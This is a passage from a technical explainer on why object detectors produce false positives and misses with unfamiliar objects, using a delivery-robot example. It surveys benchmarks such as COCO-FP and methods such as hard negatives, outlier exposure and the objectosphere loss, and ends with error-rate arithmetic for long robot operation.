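The number of correct detections is the same in both precisions, so the expression simplifies to the form given in *Beyond Known Objects*, the number of false positives on unknown objects divided by the number of all other detections. If the delivery robot's detector makes 50 detections in summer, 40 of them correct, and in winter makes the same 50 but also mistakes 5 snowmen for known objects, its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.73. The wilderness impact is 5/50, or 10%.

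Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, summarize Dhamija's experiments as finding that ordinary tests overestimate how well most detectors perform when unknown objects are present, and that detectors with an explicit background class handle unknown objects better than those with separate class scores or an objectness score. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) calls the false positives striking because many of the unknown kinds of object had probably appeared unlabeled in the training images, so the detectors had already learned some of them as background.

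Han's group ran a similar test with Faster R-CNN. They kept 5,000 VOC test images fixed and added COCO images that contained none of the 20 VOC classes.

| COCO images added | Mean average precision | Wilderness impact | Unknown objects labelled as a known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | – | – |
| 2,500 | 78.0 | 9.3% | 6,015 |
| 5,000 | 74.5 | 16.1% | 12,409 |
| 20,000 | 63.9 | 32.9% | 48,618 |

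The detector and the known objects were the same in every row, so false positives on the added images caused the entire 16-point loss. The rate stayed at about 2.4 false positives per added image. A robot's precision can therefore fall substantially because the robot meets more unfamiliar things, even if the detector doesn't change.

The last column counts every detection that scored above 0.05, and a working robot would filter out many of these errors. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the errors from 12,409 to 9,477. Wilderness impact stayed at 16% because Han's group measured it at the point where the detector finds 80% of the known objects, and the false positives counted there score above 0.1.

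Dhamija's ranking of the designs is less certain than the basic finding. In another of Han's tests, with 20 kinds of unknown object, RetinaNet had a lower wilderness impact than Faster R-CNN (14.6% against 18.4%) but made more than twice as many errors in total (38,071 against 15,118). RetinaNet has no explicit background class, so whether such a class appears to help depends on the measure. Raw error counts also depend on how many unknown objects a test contains. *FindMeIfYouCan* therefore proposes dividing them by the number of labelled unknown objects, so that results can be compared across datasets.

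### Images chosen to fool a detector

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, tested detectors on simpler pictures, most of which show one main object against a plain background. They started with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and removed every category that overlapped with COCO's 80 classes or might cause disagreement, such as compasses, which resemble clocks. This left about 600 categories. They then ran Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors of the time, on the remaining images and kept those in which it reported an object with a confidence above 0.3. People checked these images and removed any that contained a COCO object.

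The final set has 3,772 images in 50 categories. When several categories produced the same mistake, Liu's group kept only the worst. For example, koalas, sea lions and dugongs all tended to be detected as "bears", so the group kept only the dugongs. The group added these images to COCO's 5,000 validation images and measured AP50, which is mean average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AP50 on COCO | AP50 with the extra images | Loss |
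|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 | 3.1 |
| RetinaNet | 60.9 | 56.9 | 4.0 |
| Co-DETR | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |

Every detector tested did worse. Greater accuracy on COCO did not make the drop smaller, since in each YOLO family the largest model lost more points than the smallest. The two-stage detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, lost relatively little, which agrees with Dhamija's ranking. But DINO, a transformer detector without an explicit background class, lost even less.

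Confident false positives on the extra images accounted for about four fifths of YOLOv9-E's loss in mean average precision. Under COCO's stricter measure, the model scored 55.6 on COCO alone and 50.2 with the extra images added. When Liu's group discarded its detections with confidence above 0.3 on those images, the score rose to 54.5.

COCO-FP does not measure how often a detector fails in ordinary use, because its images were chosen for making a detector fail. Its more informative result is that images chosen with Co-DETR also fooled detectors of very different design, some of them more than Co-DETR itself. One explanation, based on the density formula, is that these detectors all learned from COCO, so they share the same *b*(*x*) and the same gaps in it.

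### Detectors that take class names as text

Open-vocabulary detectors take a list of class names as text and look for objects in those classes. They are trained on far larger collections of images and captions, which may well include dugongs and parasols. Liu's group tested several with COCO's 80 class names, and all of them lost accuracy on the extra images. The group then added the names of the 50 distracting categories, so that the detector could label a dugong "dugong" instead of "bear".

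| Detector | Names in the list | AP50 on COCO | AP50 with the extra images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-X | 80 | 62.6 | 57.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLO-World-X | 130 | 62.7 | 58.1 | 4.6 |
| YOLO-World-X, trained on COCO | 80 | 71.6 | 65.2 | 6.4 |
| YOLO-World-X, trained on COCO | 130 | 71.6 | 65.0 | 6.6 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 80 | 64.4 | 60.3 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 130 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 1.2 |
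| Grounding DINO-B, trained on COCO | 80 | 74.2 | 71.0 | 3.2 |
| Grounding DINO-B, trained on COCO | 130 | 69.5 | 66.9 | 2.6 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that knowing the distracting categories in advance is not particularly helpful, though their results support the idea slightly more than that suggests. The extra images lowered scores less with the longer list in three of the four comparisons, and for Grounding DINO-T the drop shrank from 4.1 points to 1.2. But the longer list also lowered both Grounding DINO models' scores on ordinary COCO images, which cancelled the benefit. Liu's group warned that Grounding DINO can give anomalous results with these added names, so part of that decline may be a software problem.

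*The Cost of Omission* (2026) reports an experiment that may explain why the names helped so little. The researchers gave detectors a short list of classes to find, then added the names of other objects. The detectors could still report only the classes on the original list. Adding names of objects in the image raised AP50 by 12.43 points on one detector, but adding the same number of names of absent objects brought little improvement. In COCO-FP, each extra image shows one kind of object, so nearly all of the 50 added names referred to objects that were not in the image.

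For the delivery robot, a list of names has much the same weakness as a set of negatives. The developers could add "parasol" and "snowman" to the list, but they would have to think of them first. The names would also have to match what is in front of the camera at that moment.

*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (November 2026) comes closer to measuring how often such detectors fail in the field. It used 4,400 forest images that contain no people, though some show belongings a lost person might leave. Without any training on forest images, OmDet-Turbo reported a person in 43% of the images and Grounding DINO in 27%. Some of the high-scoring errors were small objects on the forest floor. A third detector, OWLv2, reported nobody. This doesn't make OWLv2 the best choice, because a detector that gives everything low scores would also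 report nobody, and it would miss real people too. Training on images from the task greatly reduced the false positives of several detectors.

### Real objects scored as background

A detector can also make the opposite error and score a real object as background. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, looked inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find the step at which each missed object was lost. They distinguished five causes:

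- Proposal: no candidate region overlapped the object enough.
- Box adjustment: a candidate region did, but the step that refines its edges moved it off the object.
- Wrong class: a well-placed box scored above the threshold for a different known class.
- Background: well-placed boxes existed, but none scored above the threshold for any known class.
- Suppression: the detector found the object correctly, but non-maximum suppression deleted the box in favour of a worse-placed one with a higher score.

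They used a threshold of 0.3 and required an overlap of at least 0.5. Their robot images came from the final event of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which teams of robots searched underground spaces for objects such as backpacks, fire extinguishers and survivors. The detectors had been trained on about 28,000 images that one team had collected itself. For comparison, they also tested COCO-trained detectors on COCO and on ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light.

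| Test images | Objects missed, Faster R-CNN | of these, scored as background | Objects missed, RetinaNet | of these, scored as background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 28.8% | 58.2% | 32.7% | 77.9% |
| ExDark | 28.4% | 54.0% | 30.3% | 66.9% |
| Subterranean robots | 17.2% | 82.8% | 16.5% | 94.6% |

The underground detectors missed a smaller share of objects than the others. In nearly all of their misses, the object had a well-placed box that scored too low for every class. This happened to about one object in seven. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage had picked out each of these as a likely object, and the second stage then rejected it. Miller's group suggested that a robot could use disagreement between the stages as a warning that it may have missed something.

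Background is often, but not always, the main cause of misses. In images from a humanoid robot that watched a person turn objects in front of it, the main cause was confusion between known classes, probably because the training images lacked those viewpoints. Miller, Goode and colleagues later compared five image collections in *Why Object Detectors Fail* and found that background was the main cause in four. The exception was ObjectNet, whose pictures each show one prominent object. A detector for pedestrians alone can't confuse them with another class, so background should account for an even larger share of its misses.

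The analysis shows which step failed but not why. A backpack in a dark tunnel may score low because the training negatives included similar dark shapes, or because it looks unlike any backpack in the training set. Better negatives would help only in the first case. Using a larger main network made little difference to the pattern on COCO and ExDark.

### How one mismatch causes both errors

Let *d*(*x*) be the density of the non-objects that the robot actually meets. The correct odds for its route come from the same formula with *d* in place of *b*. If the share of pedestrians is the same in training and at work, the detector's odds differ from the correct odds by a factor of

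*d*(*x*) / *b*(*x*).

If parasols are 1,000 times as common on the route as among the training negatives, the detector's odds that a parasol is a person are 1,000 times too high. If some other kind of negative is 1,000 times rarer on the route than in training, the detector's odds that something resembling it is a person are 1,000 times too low, even when it is a person.

Both densities must add up to 1 over all appearances, so if *b* is too low for some appearances, it must be too high for others. Any mismatch therefore makes a detector overconfident about some appearances and underconfident about others. Overconfidence produces false positives when the robot meets non-objects with the under-represented appearances. Underconfidence produces false negatives when real pedestrians share the over-represented appearances, but does no harm if the over-represented negatives are all patches of sky.

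The simplified detector also shows the second effect. An unusually tall and thin pedestrian at *x* = 4 scores almost exactly 1 when the negatives include no parasols. The score falls to 0.69 if parasols make up a tenth of the negatives, and to 0.31 if they make up half. A low score is correct on a street full of parasols, where most shapes like this are parasols, but on a street without any, a score of 0.31 causes a detector with a threshold of 0.5 to miss the pedestrian unnecessarily.

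No choice of negatives would remove the errors caused by camouflage, because an owl that looks like bark has a high *b*(*x*) in any representative sample of the forest. One of the collections that Miller and Goode's group compared consists of camouflaged animals, and an especially large share of the misses on it were scored as background.

Unlabelled objects raise *b*(*x*) where it should be low. If annotators miss a random share *m* of pedestrians, the same share of training examples is labelled "background" even for an appearance that only pedestrians have, and the highest confidence the detector can learn for that appearance is 1 − *m*. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed 600 images from each of three well-known datasets and found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the objects in COCO, 18.6% in PASCAL VOC and 41.5% in KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed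 from a car. If training images had the same gaps, the limit would be about 0.87 for COCO and 0.59 for KITTI. Annotators probably miss small and half-hidden objects most, so the limit would be higher for a person in plain view and lower for one partly hidden by a parked car.

Both errors occur in underwater detection. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) reports that the largest problem for a detector of starfish, sea urchins, sea cucumbers and scallops was confusion with the background, which led to both false positives on the seabed and missed animals. Training a scallop detector with varied images, including some without scallops, greatly reduced false positives, but the detector also found fewer scallops. The formula predicts this trade-off, because extra negatives lower π and can raise *b*(*x*) for shapes that scallops share with stones.

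## What adding more negatives achieves

The simplest fix for a detector that mistakes parasols for people is to add photographs of parasols to its negatives. Developers can't list every such object beforehand, so a stronger fix is to collect a very large and varied set of negatives.

### The case for more data

The formula for the detector's odds supports this, because the mismatch factor *d*(*x*) / *b*(*x*) is 1 everywhere if developers collect negatives in the same proportions as the non-objects the robot meets. Developers don't need a photograph of every object, since new bins usually resemble old ones. Datasets have also grown since the Oxford group wrote in 2013. PASCAL VOC, a standard collection at the time, has about 11,500 images, while the main training set for SAM 3, a detector that Meta released in 2025, has 5.2 million.

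SAM 3 takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image. A negative is a phrase paired with an image that contains no matching object. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) report in *SAM 3* that negatives make up 88.5% of the pairs in their main training set. With AI models doing most of the checking, a negative pair took 6 seconds to annotate, compared with 152 seconds for a positive pair.

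Carion's group trained a lighter version of the model on existing datasets plus growing random shares of the new data. They scored how well each version judged whether the named thing was in the image, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for random ones. The score was 0.46 with existing datasets alone, 0.57 with 1% of the new data added, 0.68 with 20% and 0.71 with all of it. The last fivefold increase in new data therefore added only 0.03, and people scored 0.94. The new data also contained positives, so negatives account for only part of the improvement.

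### Parasols and flagpoles in the simplified detector

The detector that measures only how tall and narrow a shape is can show what added negatives cost. Suppose that parasols, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, replace half of its hedges, bins and parked cars. Half the training examples are still pedestrians, so the confidence for a parasol at 5 is

*f*(5) / (*f*(5) + *b*(5)) = 0.0044 / (0.0044 + 0.1995) = 0.02.

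It was almost 1 before. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector used to accept every shape above 0, and now it accepts only shapes between −0.17 and 3.73. It therefore misses the 4.2% of pedestrians who measure more than 3.73 and the 1.5% who measure less than −0.17, which raises the total missed from 2.3% to 5.7%.

Now suppose that the developers add flagpoles instead, which are taller and narrower still, with mean 8.

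| Negatives in training | Pedestrians missed | Parasols detected as people | Flagpoles detected as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, bins and cars | 2.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Half of them replaced by parasols | 5.7% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Half of them replaced by flagpoles | 1.6% | 55% | 0.2% |

Adding flagpoles to the training negatives does not lower recall, because they are so unlike pedestrians, but the detector still mistakes more than half of the parasols for people. Adding parasols does lower recall, because some resemble pedestrians, but the detector then rejects nearly all flagpoles too, even with none in its training data. Either addition makes the old negatives rarer in training, which raises the share of hedges, bins and cars reported as people from 2.3% to 3.4%.

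With parasols among the negatives, lowering the threshold to 0.23 brings missed pedestrians back down to 2.3%, but the detector then reports 19% of parasols and 6% of hedges, bins and cars as people.

A real network can sometimes avoid this trade-off by learning another cue. Suppose the detector also learns to detect legs, and pedestrians and parasols lie four standard deviations apart on this cue. They were three apart on the first, so the combined distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Parasols then cause the detector to miss 0.4% of pedestrians instead of 4.2%, and it mistakes only about 1% of parasols for people. Negatives that resemble the target can push a network to learn such a cue, if the image contains one.

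### Photographs without any target

Whole photographs without a target need no bounding boxes, so they are the easiest negatives to collect. Goswami (2020), in *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN to find 21 classes, including cars, dogs and parts of the human body, in photographs from the Open Images collection. One version trained on 77,429 photographs that contained at least one of the classes, and a second trained on those plus 79,112 photographs that contained none.

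With the object-free photographs, precision rose for 19 of the 21 classes, and its average rose from 19% to 28%. Recall rose for 10 classes and fell for 11, and its average fell by only 0.4 points. Recall fell most for arms and legs, by about 9 points each. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the second version had twice as many training images. Goswami also found missing labels in the collection, so some of the "object-free" photographs probably contained arms and legs that the detector learned as background.

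Object-free photographs work only when mixed with photographs that contain objects. When Goswami continued training the first version on object-free photographs alone, recall for people fell from 74% to 1% within 300 steps. Goswami blamed missing labels, but the drop also follows from the formula, because without positives π is 0 and so is the correct confidence for every input. Training on a plain grey image instead did little harm, presumably because grey has nothing in common with a person.

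### Non-objects that resemble the target

Some researchers call confident detections of unfamiliar objects "hallucinations". Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, reduced them by fine-tuning a finished detector, which means training it further on extra data. They asked a language model for things that resemble the detector's classes but don't belong to them, and took about 2,000 images of such things from Caltech 256, a collection of photographs sorted by category. They removed any image in which another detector found a target, then mixed the rest with the original training data and treated everything in the added images as background.

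The group tested the result on two sets of 1,000 images. One set showed objects similar to the targets, and the other showed very different objects or plain scenery. The fine-tuning data included none of the test categories, and every detection with confidence above 0.25 counted as an error. The table gives the total errors across both sets.

| Detector | Original training images | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
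|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | BDD-100K (driving) | 1,367 | 218 | 84% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD-100K (driving) | 4,210 | 636 | 85% |
| RT-DETR | BDD-100K (driving) | 4,365 | 1,393 | 68% |
| YOLOv10 | PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 457 | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 1,797 | 48% |
| RT-DETR | PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 1,930 | 51% |

Wu and colleagues report that added negatives and a separate filter together cut YOLOv10's errors on the driving data by 91%. The filter rejects a detection if the network's internal features for it are far from those of known objects. It removed 46% of the errors on its own, so adding the negatives removed another 45 percentage points.

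The group also mapped which parts of an image contributed to a detection. Before fine-tuning, false "bird" detections often depended on leaves and edges in the background. Birds in the training photographs tend to sit among leaves, so leaves alone had become evidence for a bird. After fine-tuning, detections of real objects depended less on their surroundings. A photograph of a monkey in a tree is a useful negative partly because it shows leaves without a bird.

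### Equal scores instead of a background class

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses negatives but no background class. They trained an image classifier on its known classes and on a large, varied set of other images, for which it learned to give every known class the same probability. With 20 known classes, each class should get 5%, which is below any sensible confidence threshold.

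A year earlier, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, had proposed the same target under the name "entropic open-set loss". Let *C* be the number of known classes and *S*ₖ(*x*) the probability that the network gives to class *k*. The training error is

- −ln *S*ₖ(*x*) for an example of class *k*, as in ordinary training;
- −(1/*C*) × (ln *S*₁(*x*) + … + ln *S*_C(*x*)) for a negative.

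Suppose a fruit-sorting robot knows apples, tomatoes and limes, and gives a kiwi probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The error is 1.61, and it would fall to its minimum of 1.10 if all three probabilities were one third.

Their second proposal, the objectosphere loss, also uses the features *F*(*x*), the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. Dhamija's group had noticed that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features of smaller overall length, written ‖*F*(*x*)‖. The objectosphere loss makes this difference larger by adding a penalty to the entropic loss:

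- λ × max(ξ − ‖*F*(*x*)‖, 0)² for an example of a known class;
- λ × ‖*F*(*x*)‖² for a negative.

The first penalty pushes the features of known objects to a length of at least ξ, and the second pulls the features of negatives towards zero. If the last layer has no constant terms, features of length zero give every class the same score. λ sets the weight of the penalties.

The tests used unfamiliar images of kinds absent from the training negatives. The group set the threshold so that the classifier gave a known label to 1% of these images, then measured the share of known images it still labelled correctly.

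| Known classes | Negatives | Unfamiliar test images | No negatives | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Digits | Letters | Photographs of objects | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | Half the groups in CIFAR-100 | The other half | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
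| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | Half the groups in CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

Adding negatives brought a large gain on handwriting, and the new losses brought a further gain. Both gains were much smaller on photographs, which are closer to a robot's task. Multiplying each score by the length of the features raised the last two results to 43% and 55%.

The delivery robot's developers couldn't use the entropic loss unmodified. Pedestrians are the only known class, so *C* is 1, the single probability is always 1, and the error is zero for every negative. The developers would need to keep a background output or rely on the length of the features.

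Geiß, Baresch and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Automatic Object Registration for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Manufacturing*, tried the objectosphere loss on the detector of an industrial robot that sorts plastic fruit into baskets. They trained Faster R-CNN to find apples, tomatoes and limes, and added two images each of 20 other objects as background. Ficus fruits and kiwis were not among the 20, and with ordinary training the detector reported most of them as known fruit, usually as apples with a confidence above 0.8. The objectosphere loss reduced these errors. After Geiß and colleagues added a term that pulls the features of each known class towards their average, the detector reported a kiwi as known fruit only once, though it still reported some of the ficus. The test used only 31 unfamiliar fruits on a white background, a far easier setting than a pavement. Even so,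 the group warned that added unknown objects "can barely cover the near infinite variety of the background space".

Artificial objects can also add variety. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a method that inserts synthetic outliers into street scenes and trains the detector to report them as an extra "unknown" class. The method uses no photographs of real unfamiliar objects. It suits a robot that must notice every obstacle, including kinds that nobody listed.

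### Text prompts for absent objects

Carion and colleagues built SAM 3's hardest negatives by a form of hard-negative mining. They looked for phrases that described nothing in an image but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 still outlined something. They then trained models with different numbers of these phrases per image. The table gives the Matthews coefficient for how well each model detects whether the named thing is present, and an F1 score for how well it outlines the thing. F1 combines precision and recall. They computed it only on images that contain the thing, and counted only detections with a confidence above 0.5.

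| Hard negatives per image | Is it present? (Matthews coefficient) | Outlining it when present (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

If half the phrases were negatives and both kinds of mistake were equally common, a rise from 0.44 to 0.68 would mean wrong answers fell from 28% to 16%. The first five phrases per image produced three quarters of the gain.

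SAM 3 also has a presence token, which estimates the probability that the named thing is anywhere in the image. The model multiplies each region's score by this probability, so a region that scores 0.9 ends up with 0.09 if the presence probability is 0.1. A phrase that matches nothing in the image trains only the presence token, and the region scores are trained on images that contain the thing. In a separate comparison, the token raised the Matthews coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82, but F1 fell from 65.4 to 63.4. For the delivery robot, a presence token would help most on empty streets. On a busy pavement the named thing is nearly always present, so the token would hardly lower the score of a parasol.

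Tests from 2026 show how much of the problem remains. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) searched images of eight apartments for objects, 30% of which were absent. They ran SAM 3 on every stored image of an apartment. It correctly reported nothing for 67.6% of the absent objects and falsely detected the rest in at least one image. The number of images is part of the reason. If SAM 3 checks 1,000 independent images, a false positive in about one image in 2,500 is enough to produce this result.

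Paul and colleagues raised the share of correct rejections to 92.5% by searching written descriptions of the images first and running SAM 3 only on the five best matches. However, the share of present objects that the system found fell from 72.5% to 63.8%. On a small robot in a university building, the same method wrongly reported one of 15 absent objects as present and located as many of the present ones as the full search did.

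Detectors also have trouble when only part of an object is absent. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used 452 pairs of photographs, with an essential part edited out of one photograph in each pair. Three detectors, prompted with the name of the part, gave the intact photograph the higher score at most 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rest of the object apparently counts as strong evidence that the part is present.

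Adding negatives would not fix every such error. According to *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), a detector run on real video reported the target as present in almost every frame where something hid it from view. The detector was pointing at another object of the same kind, so the category was correct, but a robot that has to pick up a particular cup would have the wrong object.

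### How much recall real detectors lose

Based on the simplified detector, negatives close to the target should remove more false positives than distant ones, but also reduce accuracy more. Wu's group tested this with YOLOv10 on the driving data. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to rank candidate categories by how close their names are to those of the driving classes.

| Added negatives | Errors on unfamiliar objects | Mean average precision on known objects |
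|---|---|---|
| None | 1,344 | 26.3 |
| Least similar categories | 334 | 25.2 |
| Most similar categories | 203 | 24.6 |

The result matches the prediction, but the differences in accuracy are small. When the group measured similarity from images instead of names, the gap shrank to 0.3 points.

A loss of one or two points of mean average precision may hide a larger loss of recall, because the measure covers all thresholds and a robot uses only one. In another experiment, Wu's group changed Faster R-CNN to discard any detection that scored highest as background. On the driving data, mean average precision fell by only 1.2 points, but recall fell from 72% to 64%, while precision rose from 61% to 76%. The experiment changed the decision rule, not the negatives, so it doesn't show how much adding negatives reduces recall, but it does mean that developers should measure recall at the threshold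 the robot will use.

Some detectors showed no measurable loss. SAM 3's F1 score stayed level as the number of hard negatives grew, although a gain in precision could have masked a small loss of recall. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* reports that training on forest images raised average recall for people in three of four detectors, by up to 7 points, and lowered it by about 1 point in the fourth, OWLv2. The training data included object-free scenes but also many new pictures of people among trees. The scallop detector, by contrast, found fewer scallops after training on more varied images.

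These results fit the simplified example. Recall falls when the new negatives look like the target and the network learns no other cue to tell them apart. New positives from the same surroundings can help it learn one. If the delivery robot's developers add mannequins to the negatives, they should also add pedestrians standing still in front of shop windows to the positives.

### What carries over to kinds that nobody added

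A large collection of negatives is more useful if it also teaches the model to reject things outside the collection. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with letters as negatives also learned to reject photographs of objects, but one trained with photographs as negatives did not learn to reject letters. Letters correspond to the parasols here, and photographs to the flagpoles. Negatives close to the target also teach the model to reject things further away in the same direction, but distant negatives don't teach it to reject things near the target.

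Wu's results seem to be strong evidence for a wider effect because no test category had appeared in fine-tuning, but the detector may simply have learned to report nothing in pictures that don't look like views from a car. BDD-100K consists of images filmed from cars, whereas the added negatives were ordinary photographs centred on an object, and the test images were general photographs from Open Images. This would explain why every detector improved more on the driving data than on PASCAL VOC, whose images are ordinary photographs, and why adding even the least similar categories removed 75% of the errors. The detector couldn't use this shortcut on a snowman filmed by the delivery robot's own camera, so the reduction on a real pavement could be much smaller than 84%. The reductions of 48% to 67% on PASCAL VOC are probably a better guide.

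SAM 3's training data allows a cleaner comparison. When Carion's group added a large set of automatically labelled web images to existing datasets, the Matthews coefficient rose from 0.45 to 0.64 on general images of the same sort, but only from 0.45 to 0.51 on detailed categories of food and drink, which the set did not cover. With a second set, which people had helped to check and which did include food and drink, the coefficient reached 0.71 on general images and 0.77 on food and drink. Better labels explain some of the difference between the two sets, but the second set was ahead by only 0.07 on general images, compared with 0.26 on food and drink. Most of the improvement on food and drink therefore came from including food and drink in the data.

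Developers can greatly reduce a known error with a few images. The driving detector in Wu's study often mistook horses for pedestrians. After fine-tuning on 100 photographs of horses, it made about 300 such errors on new horse photographs, down from more than 1,000. In a separate test, 64 photographs removed over 60% of the errors, 200 removed over 80%, and further photographs added little. Errors on the training photographs fell almost to zero, so part of what the detector learned applied only to those pictures. The delivery robot's developers could correct its snowman problem in the same way, ideally with images the robot takes on its own route, but they would have to repeat the process for each new kind of object for as long as the robot is in use.

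Even with both the added negatives and the filter, the detector trained on PASCAL VOC still mistook a white tiger cub for a cat, a drilling platform at sea for a boat, and a sculpture of a bear in clothes for a person. The sculpture is the most worrying for a robot on a pavement, because it has the outline and clothes of a pedestrian. To reject it, a detector has to rely on finer details such as the face, which the robot's camera may not resolve at a distance.

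## Why errors keep appearing in long operation

If the delivery robot's developers photograph every object that their detector mistakes for a person, and retrain it each time, fewer known mistakes remain. Grimmett and colleagues at Oxford expected robots to keep making new ones. In 2013, they accepted that a larger training set helps somewhat, but proposed that the complexity of the places where robots work for long periods "will keep perplexing even the most rigorously trained classifier". In the 2016 version, they replaced "rigorously" with "expansively", which makes the claim more directly about the size of the training set.

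### The argument step by step

The two papers together contain five premises:

1. A detector can reject a non-object reliably only if its negatives include something similar.
2. Developers train the detector once, on a finite set of images.
3. A robot that works for long enough meets things that these images don't cover, because its surroundings are complex and keep changing.
4. The detector gets some of these things wrong, sometimes with high confidence.
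5. A larger training set makes such errors rarer but never eliminates them.

If all five hold, errors continue for as long as the robot operates. The group concluded that robots need classifiers that are uncertain when they are wrong.

The first premise is a little too strong, since the simplified detector rejected flagpoles after training on parasols. The second describes a choice, since developers can retrain the detector. But the robot usually has to meet a new kind of object before anyone knows to add it to the training data, so retraining can end an error sooner but not prevent it from occurring in the first place. The tests with elephants, kiwis and dugongs support the fourth premise.

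Grimmett and colleagues did not test the fifth premise. They trained every detector in their 2016 detection experiments on 500 negatives and at most 250 positives, and never varied the number of negatives to see how fast the errors fell. They said they used small training sets because they wanted to study rare, catastrophic errors, which a larger set would make rarer but not eliminate. How much the third and fifth premises matter depends on how many things a robot looks at and how many of them are new.

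### How many chances a detector gets

A camera that takes 10 frames a second for 8 hours records 288,000 frames. Suppose the detector makes one false positive per million frames, which would be an excellent record. The robot then makes one about every three and a half days, or 105 a year, and a fleet of 100 such robots makes about 10,500. To keep the fleet below one a year, the detector would have to make fewer than one false positive in about 10 billion frames.

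A YOLO26-style detector also makes a separate decision at each of 8,400 locations in every frame, so one false positive per million frames is one per 8.4 billion locations. The largest Oxford test set had 16,000 background patches, fewer than the locations such a detector examines in two frames. A detector that errs at one location in a million would probably make no mistakes on a test of that size, but it would produce about 2,400 false positives a day on the robot.

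Developers can give the detector fewer chances to make an error. According to Grimmett and colleagues, robots commonly use 3D measurements or existing maps to limit the part of each image that they scan. If the delivery robot could skip four fifths of every image, and its false positives were spread evenly across the image, it would produce 21 a year instead of 105. But total errors also increase with the size of the fleet. If the error rate falls to a tenth while the number of robots grows tenfold, the total stays the same.

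### Frames, events and causes

This arithmetic counts frames, and neighbouring frames are far from independent. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) points out that computer vision systems typically treat every image as independent, whereas a robot receives a stream of strongly correlated images. A closed parasol outside a café may stay in view for 10 seconds, or 100 frames. If the detector mistakes it for a person in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. The year's 105 false positives could come from 105 different objects, or from one parasol in a little over 10 seconds.

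Events are a better unit than frames for counting false positives. An event is one continuous false detection of one object. A robot that stops for a parasol stops once, however many frames it records. If the average event lasts 50 frames, 105 false-positive frames a year amount to about two events, so counting frames can greatly overstate how often the robot stops needlessly.

Treating frames as independent can also make a safeguard look far better than it is. Suppose the robot stops only after three detections in a row. If frames were independent and each had a one in a million chance of a false positive, three in a row would happen about once in 10¹⁸ frames. But when the parasol causes one false detection, the second and third nearly always follow, so the safeguard removes hardly any of these errors.

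Scoring by object instead of by image can greatly change a detector's results. In *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)*, Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues (2025) used cameras on a sled towed by a boat to detect crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They tested the detector on 61 starfish, each of which appeared in 16.5 images on average. The first version had an F1 score of 64% per image but 84% per starfish, because it had to find each animal only once. Repeated views therefore help to avoid false negatives, but they make false positives more likely, because a stone that stays in view for 16 images has 16 chances to score above the threshold.

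Events can also share a cause. If the delivery robot misidentifies the same parasol twice a day for a year, that makes 730 events, and the other robots in the fleet will make the same mistake with similar parasols. Adding a few photographs of parasols to the training negatives could prevent all of these errors. The number of events therefore measures how much trouble the errors cause, but developers need to count the causes to see how much work they have left.

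### How often a robot meets something new

Let an encounter be one object that the robot passes, regardless of how many frames it fills. The expected number of errors on new kinds of object each day is then

*N* × *u* × *m*,

where *N* is the number of encounters a day, *u* is the chance that an encounter is with a kind absent from training, and *m* is the chance that the detector mistakes a new kind for a person. For the delivery robot, assume 5,000 encounters a day and an *m* of 5%. Errors on familiar kinds come on top of this.

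Adding negatives mainly lowers *u*. Developers can estimate *u* without knowing what the new kinds will be. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to an idea of Alan Turing's, needs only a log of past encounters. The developers sort *n* logged encounters into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once. Then

*u* ≈ kinds seen once / *n*.

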